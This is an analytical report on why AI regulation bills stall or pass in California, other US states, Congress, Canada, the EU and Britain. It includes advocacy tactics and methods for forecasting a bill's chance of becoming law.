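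By then, a federal lawsuit had challenged the act, and a presidential executive order had targeted state AI laws. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state attorney general promised not to enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. The sponsors included Democratic leaders of both chambers, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described broad bipartisan support.

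Colorado's new law still requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when software materially influences an important decision. It drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, 2026). It should take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

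The long wait before the start date gave opponents two more years to lobby, sue and look for allies in Washington. It also meant no consumer had yet used the rights the act created, so supporters had no successes to point to.

### How Congress stops bills

A bill in the US Congress needs the approval of both chambers and the president, but most AI bills never get near a vote. In *From Proposals to Enactment*, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin traced 150 AI bills from 2017 to August 2025:

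| Last recorded position | Bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Left on a floor calendar | 13 |
| Marked only as "End" | 4 |
| Passed | 3 |
| Declined | 1 |

None of the three bills that passed was about AI safety. Some of the 2025 bills were still pending when the study ended, but any that haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will die.

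**Committees** can stop a bill by doing nothing. A majority of the House can force a bill out with a discharge petition, but this takes 218 signatures and usually means defying the majority party's leaders. Bills can also die after committee approval. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have made large companies assess their algorithms, cleared its House committee in 2022 but never got a floor vote. Speaker Nancy Pelosi had objected that it would override California's privacy law. A 2024 successor never got a committee vote, because of a dispute over whether individuals could sue, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

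**Holds** give individual senators some power to block bills. The Senate passes many bills by unanimous consent, and a senator places a hold by telling party leaders that he or she will object. Leaders can still bring the bill up, but doing so can take days of floor time, which they rarely spend on a minor bill. In July 2024, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass several bills that had already cleared committee and dealt with AI in elections. Senator Deb Fischer objected, and the bills stalled.

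**The 60-vote threshold** applies when senators refuse to end debate. Republicans hold 53 of the 100 seats in the current Senate, so even if they all vote together, they need seven more votes to pass most bills. A bill that splits both parties, as AI regulation often does, can have majority support and still fail.

These obstacles make must-pass bills attractive. Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than six decades, so a provision that gets into the final text is very likely to become law. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill. But members compete for space in the bill, and leaders of the armed services committees can refuse a provision that might endanger the rest of it.

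### Preemption gets stuck too

Existing federal law lets states regulate AI, so anyone who wants to stop the states must get a bill through every stage in Congress.

Industry groups have asked for a single national standard. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) summarizes one trade association's argument that different definitions and duties in each state raise costs for companies that operate in many states and make it harder for them to develop new products.

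In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The bill used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority. But reconciliation bills may not include provisions extraneous to the budget, and senators can force amendment votes that their leaders would prefer to avoid. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by softening it and tying it to federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for Senator Marsha Blackburn's motion to remove it, as the Cato Institute recounts.

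The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Several senators had been willing to accept some version of the moratorium until a compromise between Cruz and Blackburn collapsed. After that, they had little to gain from supporting a provision that was about to lose.

Republicans tried again in November 2025, this time through the defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passed that bill in December without the preemption provision. Unlike the moratorium, which had died in a recorded vote, the second attempt failed in private negotiations, so the public could not see which members had opposed it.

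President Trump then acted without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

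The order may have influenced legislators anyway. It listed child safety and data centers among the subjects that federal preemption should leave alone, and states passed many laws on both in 2026. Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain why fewer states had passed AI laws by July, but notes that child safety and data centers were already popular subjects, and that the states without new laws did not clearly have more broadband money at stake. Party doesn't explain much either, since 61 percent of states under full Republican control and 69 percent of those under full Democratic control had passed an AI law by July 1.

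In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years and, in return, offer supporters of regulation twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

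By early December 2026, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the Democrats' gains in the midterms, but thinks a federal standard is possible. Bargaining may be easier in the new Congress if Republicans still want preemption and Democrats have more power to demand audits in exchange.

### Where the executive controls the timetable

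In parliamentary systems, the government usually decides which bills get time, so a majority government can pass an AI law much more easily than a California senator can, and can also let one die without persuading anybody.

**Canada's** Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, was part of a larger government bill, C-27, introduced in June 2022. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, so all unfinished government bills lapsed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says the act failed in committee, but the committee never rejected it. The House can revive a bill after prorogation, but because of an election that April, any new attempt had to start from the beginning.

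Canada's AI bill died as a side effect of a political crisis, when Trudeau prorogued Parliament for other reasons. It was vulnerable because the committee had spent so long on it. Critics had complained that the government consulted too few people before introducing it and left too many details to later regulations.

**The European Commission** proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. The Commission alone can propose most EU laws, and it can usually withdraw a proposal until the Parliament and the member governments have adopted it. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Neither the Parliament nor the governments had voted the proposal down, and the Parliament's lead negotiator, Axel Voss, wanted to continue.

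Unlike a bill held in California, the directive died with a published reason. But the reason was very short, and it was convenient for the Commission, which was under pressure from industry and the US government to reduce regulation.

**Britain's** government has not introduced a dedicated AI bill. In July 2024, the Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* said a draft might appear within months. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a bill. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

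Individual members can introduce their own bills, but these seldom become law without the government's help. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, got a bill to create an AI authority through the House of Lords in 2024. It died when the government called an election before the Commons had considered it.

Britain's missing bill is an example of the decisions that never happen, which Bachrach and Baratz wrote about. A tracker that counts only introduced bills would miss it and show that the British government had never lost a bill on AI.

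### The stopping points compared

This table shows where the best-known oversight bill in each of Connecticut, Virginia, New York and Colorado stopped or lost much of its content. Lesser-known bills in those states probably stall in committee more often.

| Place | Main stopping point | Who controls it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Committees, including the suspense file | Chairs and legislative leaders | That the bill stopped, seldom why |
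| Connecticut | The House floor, before a vote | House leaders, influenced by the governor | The governor's threat, but no vote |
| Virginia | The governor's desk | The governor | A veto with reasons |
| New York | Between passage and signature | The governor and legislative leaders | Both texts, but not the bargaining |
| Colorado | Between signature and the start date | The legislature and governor | Votes on each change |
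| US Congress | Committees | Chairs and party leaders | A referral and then silence |
| Canada | The end of a parliamentary session | The prime minister | The date, but no decision on the bill |
| European Union | Withdrawal of the proposal | The Commission | A short published reason |
| Britain | Before introduction | The prime minister and cabinet | Promises, but no bill |

### Do the predictions hold outside California?

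The evidence supports the prediction about **narrow bills**, one of six from the veto-points literature. The percentages that Gluck and colleagues give imply that about 28 of the 2025 bills dealt with automated decisions in general, and at most three of those became law. Five of about 21 health care bills became law, as did four of about nine chatbot bills (one law counts in both groups). The advantage was smaller in 2026. By July, states had enacted 14 of more than 100 chatbot bills, or at most 14 percent, compared with 12 percent of all AI bills in 2025. Narrow bills may pass at a high rate at first and then attract so many imitations that most of them fail.

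**Disclosure** also did better than stricter duties. Connecticut, New York and Colorado all kept disclosure rules while dropping stronger ones. Texas's broad 2025 law lost many of its duties for private companies but kept some on transparency. These cases show what remains after bargaining, but they don't show that a bill limited to disclosure is likely to pass. Illinois is an exception, having passed a frontier-model bill in 2026 that requires yearly outside audits, which neither California's SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

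Nobody has properly tested whether cheap bills pass more often, because the national trackers don't record costs. In Denford and colleagues' data, 39 percent of bills on government structures passed, compared with 15.5 percent of bills on transparency and trust. Many of the bills on government structures require little of companies, so weak opposition could explain their success as well as low cost could. Their success also suggests that AI study bills do poorly in California more because of the Assembly's suspense file than because such bills do poorly in general.

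The evidence is mixed on whether each added gatekeeper favors the status quo. States enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate, according to Khan and colleagues, and Congress has more obstacles than most states. But the many long-shot bills in Congress also lower the federal rate. Britain is harder to explain, because its government faces few veto players and still has no dedicated AI law. Having fewer gatekeepers makes a law easier to pass only if the government wants one.

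**Bills came back weaker** in Connecticut, and so did Colorado's law. Preemption also weakened, from a ten-year moratorium in 2025 to a three-year freeze with audits in 2026. Legislators make concessions when they need other people's agreement, whether they want to regulate AI or prevent regulation.

The prediction that enacted laws are hard to repeal held in Colorado in 2025 but failed in 2026. The act survived the 2025 session because legislators could not agree on how to change it. By 2026 they could, and the governor had never liked the original. In the model, a law is safe only while some veto player prefers it to every likely replacement, and by May 2026 no veto player still preferred the act.

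The EU's AI Act also shows that enacted rules are vulnerable before they take effect. In May 2026, EU institutions agreed to delay parts of it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists that decision among the signs of concern about overregulation that preceded Colorado's repeal. Repeal should become harder once companies have paid to comply and people have begun to use their new rights. That prediction can be tested from January 2027, when the RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement law take effect.

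## What should advocates do differently?

Advocates for an AI bill should spend more time on the appropriations committees and less on floor votes, because far more bills die on the suspense file than lose a vote. Opponents of AI regulation can use the same advice to stop a bill or to pass one of their own, such as one that loosens an existing law.

Nobody has tested this advice in an experiment. Most of the evidence comes from a few California bills, and some experienced legislators followed the advice and still lost.

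### Lowering the cost estimate

An AI bill can require a lot from companies and still cost the state little. The state's costs come from new work for agencies and courts, so the bill's sponsor can lower the state's estimated cost by changing who does that work, when it starts or who pays for it.

New staff are often a large part of a bill's cost. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) lists three permanent positions at the Department of Technology and six at the Office of Emergency Services for the bill, which covers AI in critical infrastructure. The bill's author could have told agencies to use existing AI training instead of having the department develop its own. But the department accounted for less than a third of the known first-year costs, so the bill would still have been expensive.

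The August 2026 results from the Assembly Appropriations Committee show which savings it accepts. It let the state reuse existing campaign materials for lung cancer screening signs (SB 1124) and made it optional for the education department to monitor a school health program (SB 608). It also delayed the start of at least eight bills. But an agency may never carry out an optional duty, and a later start date moves the cost to another budget year while the old rules stay in place.

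Adding fees to a bill, as the committee did with SB 804 on hydrogen pipelines, helps less than it appears to. The Senate ignores fee revenue when it decides which bills go on its file, and a charge that legally counts as a tax needs a two-thirds vote.

Letting people sue adds court costs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of the vetoed bill on chatbots for children, puts an eight-hour court day at about $10,500. Five such days would cost $52,500, above the Senate's $50,000 threshold for the General Fund. Removing the right to sue therefore makes a bill cheaper for the state but weaker.

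Opponents can do the reverse and ask every affected agency for an estimate. The bill then looks more expensive without anyone exaggerating.

### Is cost the real reason?

If cost decided which bills the committees hold, the expensive ones should die more often. Estimates for three AI bills don't show a clear pattern:

| Bill | Committee and date of decision | Estimated cost to the state | Result |
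|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1018, automated decisions | Senate, August 2025 | Nearly $80 million at four state bodies, plus unknown costs elsewhere | Released |
| SB 833, critical infrastructure | Assembly, August 2026 | $6.4 million in known first-year costs, possibly tens of millions a year in total | Held |
| SB 833, earlier version | Senate, May 2025 | About $933,000 a year, plus unknown costs elsewhere | Released |
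| AB 1064, chatbots for children | Senate, August 2025 | About $500,000 or less for the Department of Justice, plus unknown court costs | Released |

The AB 1018 figure comes from a floor alert by CalChamber (2025), which opposed the bill and cited the Senate committee's analysis. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* also describes large costs, including possibly millions at the state water board.

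A high cost estimate does not always stop a bill, since the most expensive one got off the file. The committees have also held bills that were probably low-cost. By August 2025 the Senate committee had held SB 366, a study of AI and workers' well-being, and SB 579, which would have created a working group on AI and mental health. SB 833, however, survived when its estimate was low and died when it was high, although a different committee made the second decision, on a different version of the bill.

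Cost is probably a real constraint that strong support can overcome. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists the California branch of the Service Employees International Union among that bill's sponsors, whereas SB 833 had only two listed supporters when it passed the Senate. The source of the money may matter too. SB 833 would have drawn heavily on the General Fund, while the Justice Department's costs for AB 1064 would have come from a special fund.

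A lower cost estimate can also help a bill after the suspense hearing. CalChamber put AB 1018's cost at the top of its floor alert, and the Senate did not vote on the bill that year.

Narrowing a bill doesn't necessarily make it cheaper. The Senate Appropriations Committee adopted a narrower definition of "companion chatbot" for AB 1064 on suspense day, but the Justice Department's estimate stayed the same. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* credited recent amendments with reducing the cost, though it may have been referring to later changes. Before agreeing to narrow a bill to save money, its author should ask the agency whether the change would lower its estimate.

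### Negotiating before suspense day

It is too late to offer a compromise once the committee announces its results. The earlier public hearing is also a poor place to offer one, since it covers only costs. At one hearing, Anna Caballero, then the Senate committee's chair, gave each lead witness two minutes, according to a CalMatters transcript.

Opponents of AB 1018 timed their work well. CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a coalition letter to the committee, is dated five days before the bill's August 18 hearing. The day after the hearing, the Judicial Council, the policymaking body for California's courts, wrote to Caballero that it would oppose the bill unless the author amended it (*AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025*, 2025). The committee did not decide until August 29, which left time for a deal.

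An "oppose unless amended" letter from a state body is useful to supporters because it states the changes the body wants. Making those changes could both remove an opponent and reduce the bill's cost.

Talks with the governor's staff should start just as early, since a chair may hold a bill that the governor is likely to veto. SB 1119, the 2026 law on children and chatbots, shows the benefits and drawbacks of negotiating widely. Forlini reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic all took part, and that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law's requirements because it does not allow users under 18. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes companies seeking wording in state bills that would exempt some of their key products. Legislators need companies' technical knowledge, but they should ask someone independent to check which products each proposed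 definition leaves out.

Floor work still matters when leaders may not call a vote. AB 1018 returned to the Senate floor in August 2026 in a much shorter form. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* lists as the last action an August 30 order to put the bill in line for a final vote, with one day left in the session. At that stage, one conversation with the Senate leader would probably help more than a rally aimed at members who would vote yes anyway.

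### Choosing the right author

The legislator who introduces a bill, its author, has to ask the committee chair to release it. An author has an advantage if the chair needs them for something else. It helps to have a respected author in each house, because a costly bill usually goes to the suspense file in both. SB 1119 had Steve Padilla in the Senate and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks in the Assembly. Wicks, who chairs the Assembly Appropriations Committee, asked to become a joint author on the day her committee released the bill.

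That doesn't prove Wicks's support saved the bill. Chairs may prefer to join bills that are already likely to pass.

Chairing a policy committee does not guarantee that a legislator's own AI bills will pass. Christopher Cabaldon chairs the Senate's privacy committee (Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 1248 (Cabaldon)*, 2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1248* records that Senate Appropriations held his SB 1248, on state agencies' automated decisions, in May 2026, which brings the number of AI measures known to have died at that year's main suspense hearings to ten. In August its Assembly counterpart held Cabaldon's SB 1106, on agentic AI. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and still lost AB 412, on copyrighted training data.

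An influential author also has other bills to protect, so advocates should ask at the start which provisions the author will insist on if the chair demands a trade.

### Deciding what to give up

Before anyone asks for a concession, supporters should agree on which provisions they can give up, since the last weeks of a session leave little time to think. They also need to know what they will get in return. SB 833's author gave up incident reporting to satisfy business groups, but those groups had no power to release the bill from the suspense file.

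AB 1064's supporters made a similar mistake, or had similar bad luck. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes Senate amendments that removed several provisions opponents disliked and significantly narrowed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway. A bill's author should try to get something specific in return for each important provision they give up, such as a written withdrawal of opposition or an assurance from the governor's staff.

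Advocates should give a bill's definitions as much attention as the duties it imposes. Under AB 1064's narrower definition, a product counted as a companion chatbot only if it maintained a persona that offered companionship or claimed to provide therapy. A general-purpose assistant without such a persona could have fallen outside the bill.

Adding extra provisions just to give them away is risky. SB 833 had no listed opponents until its author added incident reporting.

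### Is a weak law better than none?

One side of this dispute argues that legislators can strengthen a weak law later. Its best example is SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which SB 1119 strengthened within a year.

The other side argues that a weak law takes away the pressure for a strong one. SB 243 also supports this argument, since Newsom cited it when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill. Without SB 243, he would have had to either sign AB 1064 or veto it and leave children with no new protections.

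SB 243, a weak law, helped to block the stronger AB 1064 in October 2025 but did not prevent a stronger law in September 2026. Pressure for a stronger law lasted partly because Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that sponsored AB 1064, kept campaigning.

Advocates should decide whether to accept a weak law mainly by considering how hard it will be to change. The legislature can amend an ordinary statute by majority vote, so a weak one is usually worth having. A weak federal law that preempts state laws is much more dangerous for supporters of regulation, because it would stop states from adding to it. A weak state law may delay stronger rules by only a year, so opponents of regulation have good reason to ask for preemption in return for accepting a weak law.

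SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, will be another test if legislators try to add the compulsory audits it lacks.

### Planning for a second session

A bill's first defeat can show its author what to change. In his veto message on AB 1064, quoted in a California Legislature analysis of a later bill, Newsom promised to work with legislators on another approach. Advocates should respond to such an offer within weeks, while the governor's staff still remember the bill and before companies have drafted their own version.

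Delay can also help opponents. Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 412 in 2025, making it a two-year bill. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the bill, called the delay a significant victory. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill the next year. AB 1405, on AI auditors, was also a two-year bill, but it became law.

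Advocates should introduce ambitious bills in the first year of a two-year session, when a stalled bill can still come back in the second. The next such year in California is 2027. Advocates should use the break between the two years to find money, settle disputes with agencies and update deadlines, which nobody did for SB 833.

### Going around a gatekeeper

**Budget bills** can get a policy past a hostile committee chair, because the governor and legislative leaders need to pass a budget. Connecticut funded its online AI academy this way after its broader AI bill stalled. This route requires the leaders' support and gives the public less chance to examine each provision. Opponents of state AI laws have also tried it, seeking to preempt those laws through federal budget and defense bills.

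**Executive orders** are faster than legislation, but they are mostly limited to directing state agencies, and the next governor can cancel them. They can also weaken the case for a bill, as Newsom's 2023 order on AI may have done with SB 833.

**Replacing a bill's text** after it passes the first house avoids that house's committees, although the first house must still accept the changes. SB 1106 passed the Senate 39–0 as a bill on data brokers and was then rewritten to cover agentic AI, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026). The change explains why the bill was not on the Senate's suspense file in May. The Senate vote was not evidence of support for the new version, which died in the Assembly.

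### What happened to the 2026 ballot measures?

Ballot measures avoid the legislature and the governor's veto, but none of the California proposals on chatbots and children reached voters in 2026.

A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed an initiative that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI then filed its own. CalMatters reported that OpenAI's version largely restated existing law, and that under the terms of each initiative, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail if both passed. A company could thus use a popular but weak measure to cancel a strict one.

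In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It included age checks and limits on advertising and the use of children's data. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* also lists independent audits. But Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the merged version replaced families' right to sue with enforcement by the attorney general.

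Other advocates argued in a coalition letter, described by EPIC, that the measure would lock in protections that were too narrow and let a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides write its own rules. Two other groups said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that it would shield technology companies from accountability. Legislators generally find it hard to amend an initiative after voters approve it, so a mistake could have lasted for years.

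Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the initiative campaign, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that SB 1119 and a companion bill, AB 2023, sought to build on the initiative's framework. AB 2023 would have restored the right to sue by letting harmed children seek damages, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)*. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, linked the company's support for SB 1119 to its work on the initiative. The initiative therefore seems to have helped produce a law without going to a vote.

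Ballot measures have worked as leverage before. In 2024, proponents withdrew six California initiatives that had already qualified, some after deals with the governor and legislature, according to Ballotpedia.

A threat to go to the ballot is credible only if its backers can pay for a campaign. In California, an initiative to change state law needed 546,651 valid signatures in 2026. Alexander Oldham proposed two state AI commissions, one on safety and one on public benefit. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* and *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* show that the state cleared both for signature gathering in early February. Both were withdrawn on February 26.

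### Changing the procedure

Advocates who keep losing without an explanation could try to change the rules. Four proposals come up most often.

**Published reasons** for holding a bill would show its author whether to cut costs, fix the drafting or give up. Jonathan Mehta Stein of California Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, told CalMatters that legislators should explain these decisions even when a bill only makes a political statement. Chairs could write "cost" beside every held bill, which would look open but give the author no useful information. Requiring them to name the decisive provision or expense would help.

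**Recorded votes** would show who supported a hold. Time is a weak objection, because at 30 seconds each, votes on all 229 bills held in August 2026 would have taken the two committees together less than two hours. A better objection is that members might release bad bills to avoid a public "no" and leave the governor to veto them. Members who had voted against a bill might also find it harder to accept an improved version later.

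**Guaranteed hearings**, which Colorado has had since 1988, would let the public testify on every bill. Peverill Squire, a political scientist at the University of Missouri, told CalMatters that such guarantees make legislatures less efficient and may not add much transparency, because leaders have other ways to prevent a thorough debate. Under such a rule, California would have needed at least 668 more hearings in 2023–24, many of them on bills with little support.

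**Fewer bills per member** would give staff more time for each one, and Mehta Stein thinks authors would demand better answers about their remaining bills. But a tight limit may discourage members from trying unfamiliar subjects, or lead them to combine several ideas in one bill. Members introduced about 13 percent fewer bills over the session under California's new limit of 35, but the combined hold rate in May 2025 was about the same as a year earlier.

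Published reasons are the best reform to start with, because they would take little effort and help bill authors on every side. Each house writes its own rules, so the leaders who benefit from the present system would have to agree to the change. Colorado's reformers went to the voters instead. Doing the same in California would probably take a constitutional amendment, and the California Secretary of State says one proposed in 2026 needs 874,641 signatures.

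## How should forecasters estimate a bill's chances?

Forecasters should estimate a bill's chance of passing each remaining stage and multiply the results. They should give little weight to how easily it won its last vote. For example, SB 833, on AI in critical infrastructure, won votes of 12–0, 6–0, 37–0 and 15–0 before a committee held it.

A vote helps predict a bill's fate only if bills that later die get different votes from bills that become law. In California the votes are mostly similar, because Democrats almost never vote "no". Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80 percent of bills that become law pass their first house unanimously, and so do 70 percent of the bills that die later. A forecaster who gave a bill a 50 percent chance of becoming law should raise that to only 53 percent after a unanimous vote.

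Passing a vote leaves a bill with one less stage to get through, but forecasters shouldn't confuse passing that stage with passing the rest. The chances also differ by stage in Congress. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) found that about 85 percent of House bills did not survive committee, while nearly 90 percent of those that committees recommended went on to pass a floor vote.

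### Multiplying the stages

For a costly California bill that has reached its first suspense file, the main calculation is:

P(law) = P(first release) × P(second release, given the first) × P(signature, given passage)

In May 2026 the two committees together released 73 percent of the bills on their files, based on the totals that CalMatters reported, and in August they again released 73 percent. Governor Newsom approved about 90 percent of the 1,160 bills that CalMatters counted on his desk that year. The bill's chance was therefore:

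0.73 × 0.73 × 0.90 ≈ 0.48

The combined chance is about one half, before counting any other stage, but it depends heavily on the year. With rates from 2024, when the state had a deficit and Newsom vetoed more bills, it falls to 0.68 × 0.67 × 0.84, or 38 percent. Forecasters often have to combine rates from different years. When they do, they should calculate the chance for both a good year and a bad one to see how much it changes.

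A newly introduced bill must also survive the legislative stages other than the suspense file. In the 2023–24 session, 29 percent of bills died at those stages, which puts the chance of passing all of them at about 71 percent. Multiplying that by the 48 percent chance of surviving both the suspense file and the governor gives 34 percent. Leaving out the governor gives 38 percent, close to the result for AI bills in 2025, when at most 36 percent could still reach Newsom after the August hearings.

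| Where a costly bill stands | Chance of becoming law at 2026 rates |
|---|---|
| Just introduced | 34% |
| On its first suspense file | 48% |
| Released from the first file | 66% |
| Released from the second file | 90% |

The last three rows are upper limits because they leave out floor votes and the second house's policy committee. For example, AB 1018, on automated decisions, cleared its second suspense file in August 2025 and then stalled on the Senate floor.

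The stages are also not independent, since one person's opinion can affect several of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks the governor is equally likely to be friendly or hostile to a bill. If the governor is friendly, the chair releases the bill 80 percent of the time and the governor signs it 95 percent of the time. If the governor is hostile, those chances fall to 50 and 30 percent. The bill's chance is then 76 percent with a friendly governor and 15 percent with a hostile one, for an average of about 46 percent. Averaging each stage first and then multiplying gives only about 41 percent. When one unknown affects several stages, working out each case separately and averaging at the end is better.

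### Adjusting for a particular bill

Forecasters should say which of their adjustments come from counts and which are only judgments, so that other people know what to argue with.

| Factor | Adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Author's party | Release rate of 48% for Republicans and 68% for Democrats | Measured, at one Assembly hearing in May 2025 |
| The bill only asks for a study | Release rate of about 40% on the Assembly's file | Measured, on 20 bills |
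| Budget deficit | 5 to 10 points off each release rate | Measured, on a handful of hearings |
| The bill is about AI | None | Measured, on 22 measures |
| High cost to the state | Up to 10 points off each release rate, less if the bill has powerful backers | Judged |
| Named business opposition | Little on suspense day, more at earlier stages | Judged |
| The governor's signals | Signature chance anywhere from 20% to 98% | Judged |
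| An earlier version failed | Up if the governor vetoed it and the new text meets the objections, otherwise none | Judged |

The adjustment for cost is small because the evidence is weak. AB 1018 was released from its suspense file with a far higher cost estimate than SB 833, which was held. If forecasters ignore a bill's cost because unions support it, they should not also raise the forecast for that support.

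The last adjustment is based on only a few cases, in which three vetoed bills led to laws and stalled bills on automated decisions had successors that also stalled. A forecaster has no reason to expect a different result when a held bill is reintroduced with the same text, unless the chair or the budget has changed.

Forecasters should start from the passage rate of the legislature considering the bill. *Describing the Data*, a book chapter on state legislatures, reports that about a quarter of bills pass where one party controls both chambers and about a tenth where each party controls one. A forecaster who used the one-party figure for California, where about 41 percent of bills became law in 2023–24, would start much too low.

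### Why high accuracy can mean little

Researchers have trained statistical models to forecast bills, and some report accuracy above 90 percent, which is easy to achieve when nearly all bills fail. Nay (2017), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, studied almost 70,000 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015. Only 2,513 became law, so predicting that every bill will fail would be right 96 percent of the time but would miss every bill that passed into law.

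Yano and colleagues' results show that a forecast can have a low error rate without identifying any of the bills that survive. They trained models on House bills from 1993 to 2008 and tested them on the 6,571 bills of the next Congress, of which 828 survived committee. Predicting that every bill would die in committee gave an error rate of 12.6 percent. A model that used facts about the sponsor and committee cut this to 11.8 percent, and adding the words of the bills cut it to 9.6 percent.

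The full model's advantage is clearer in the number of surviving bills each method found. Of the 828 survivors, the first rule found none, the second found 119 and the full model found 314. When the full model predicted that a bill would survive, it was right 72 percent of the time, but it missed most of the survivors.

Three other scores are more useful than accuracy:

- **The Brier score** is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the bill became law and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent for a bill that dies scores 0.81, and a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.36.
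- **Log loss** is the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It punishes misplaced certainty more severely. A forecaster who gives a future law no chance at all gets an infinitely bad score.
- **AUC**, the area under a curve that compares correct and false alarms, is the chance that a model ranks a random success above a random failure. A model that gives every bill the same probability scores 0.5, however rare success is.

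No single accuracy measure is enough. A Brier score can look excellent simply because few bills pass. Forecasting 3.6 percent for every bill in Nay's data would score about 0.035, so a model has to beat that number. AUC measures only how well a model ranks bills, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged. A forecaster should report a Brier score or log loss next to the score from forecasting the base rate for every bill, and check whether about 30 percent of the bills given a 30 percent chance pass.

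### What the models have learned

Nay trained a model on bills from earlier Congresses, used it to predict outcomes in the next one, and repeated the process up to the 113th. The model's AUC was 0.85 with the text and facts available at introduction and 0.96 with the latest version of each bill. The second score is less impressive than it looks, because a bill that members have amended several times usually already has somebody powerful pushing it.

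*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) is the largest test of forecasting on state bills. It used about a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and predicted which would get through committee and reach the floor. On average, 41 percent did. The rate was below 15 percent in New Jersey and Massachusetts, and about 75 percent in Arkansas and in Colorado, which guarantees bills a hearing.

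| Information the model used | Accuracy | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's most common outcome | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Title and short description | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Sponsors | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Committee and basic facts about the bill | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| All of these, at introduction | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| All of these, plus later events | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.97 |

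A bill's sponsor and committee were each more informative about its chances than its title and description. This fits the veto-points literature, but the model used only about 35 words of each bill, and the full text might have been more informative.

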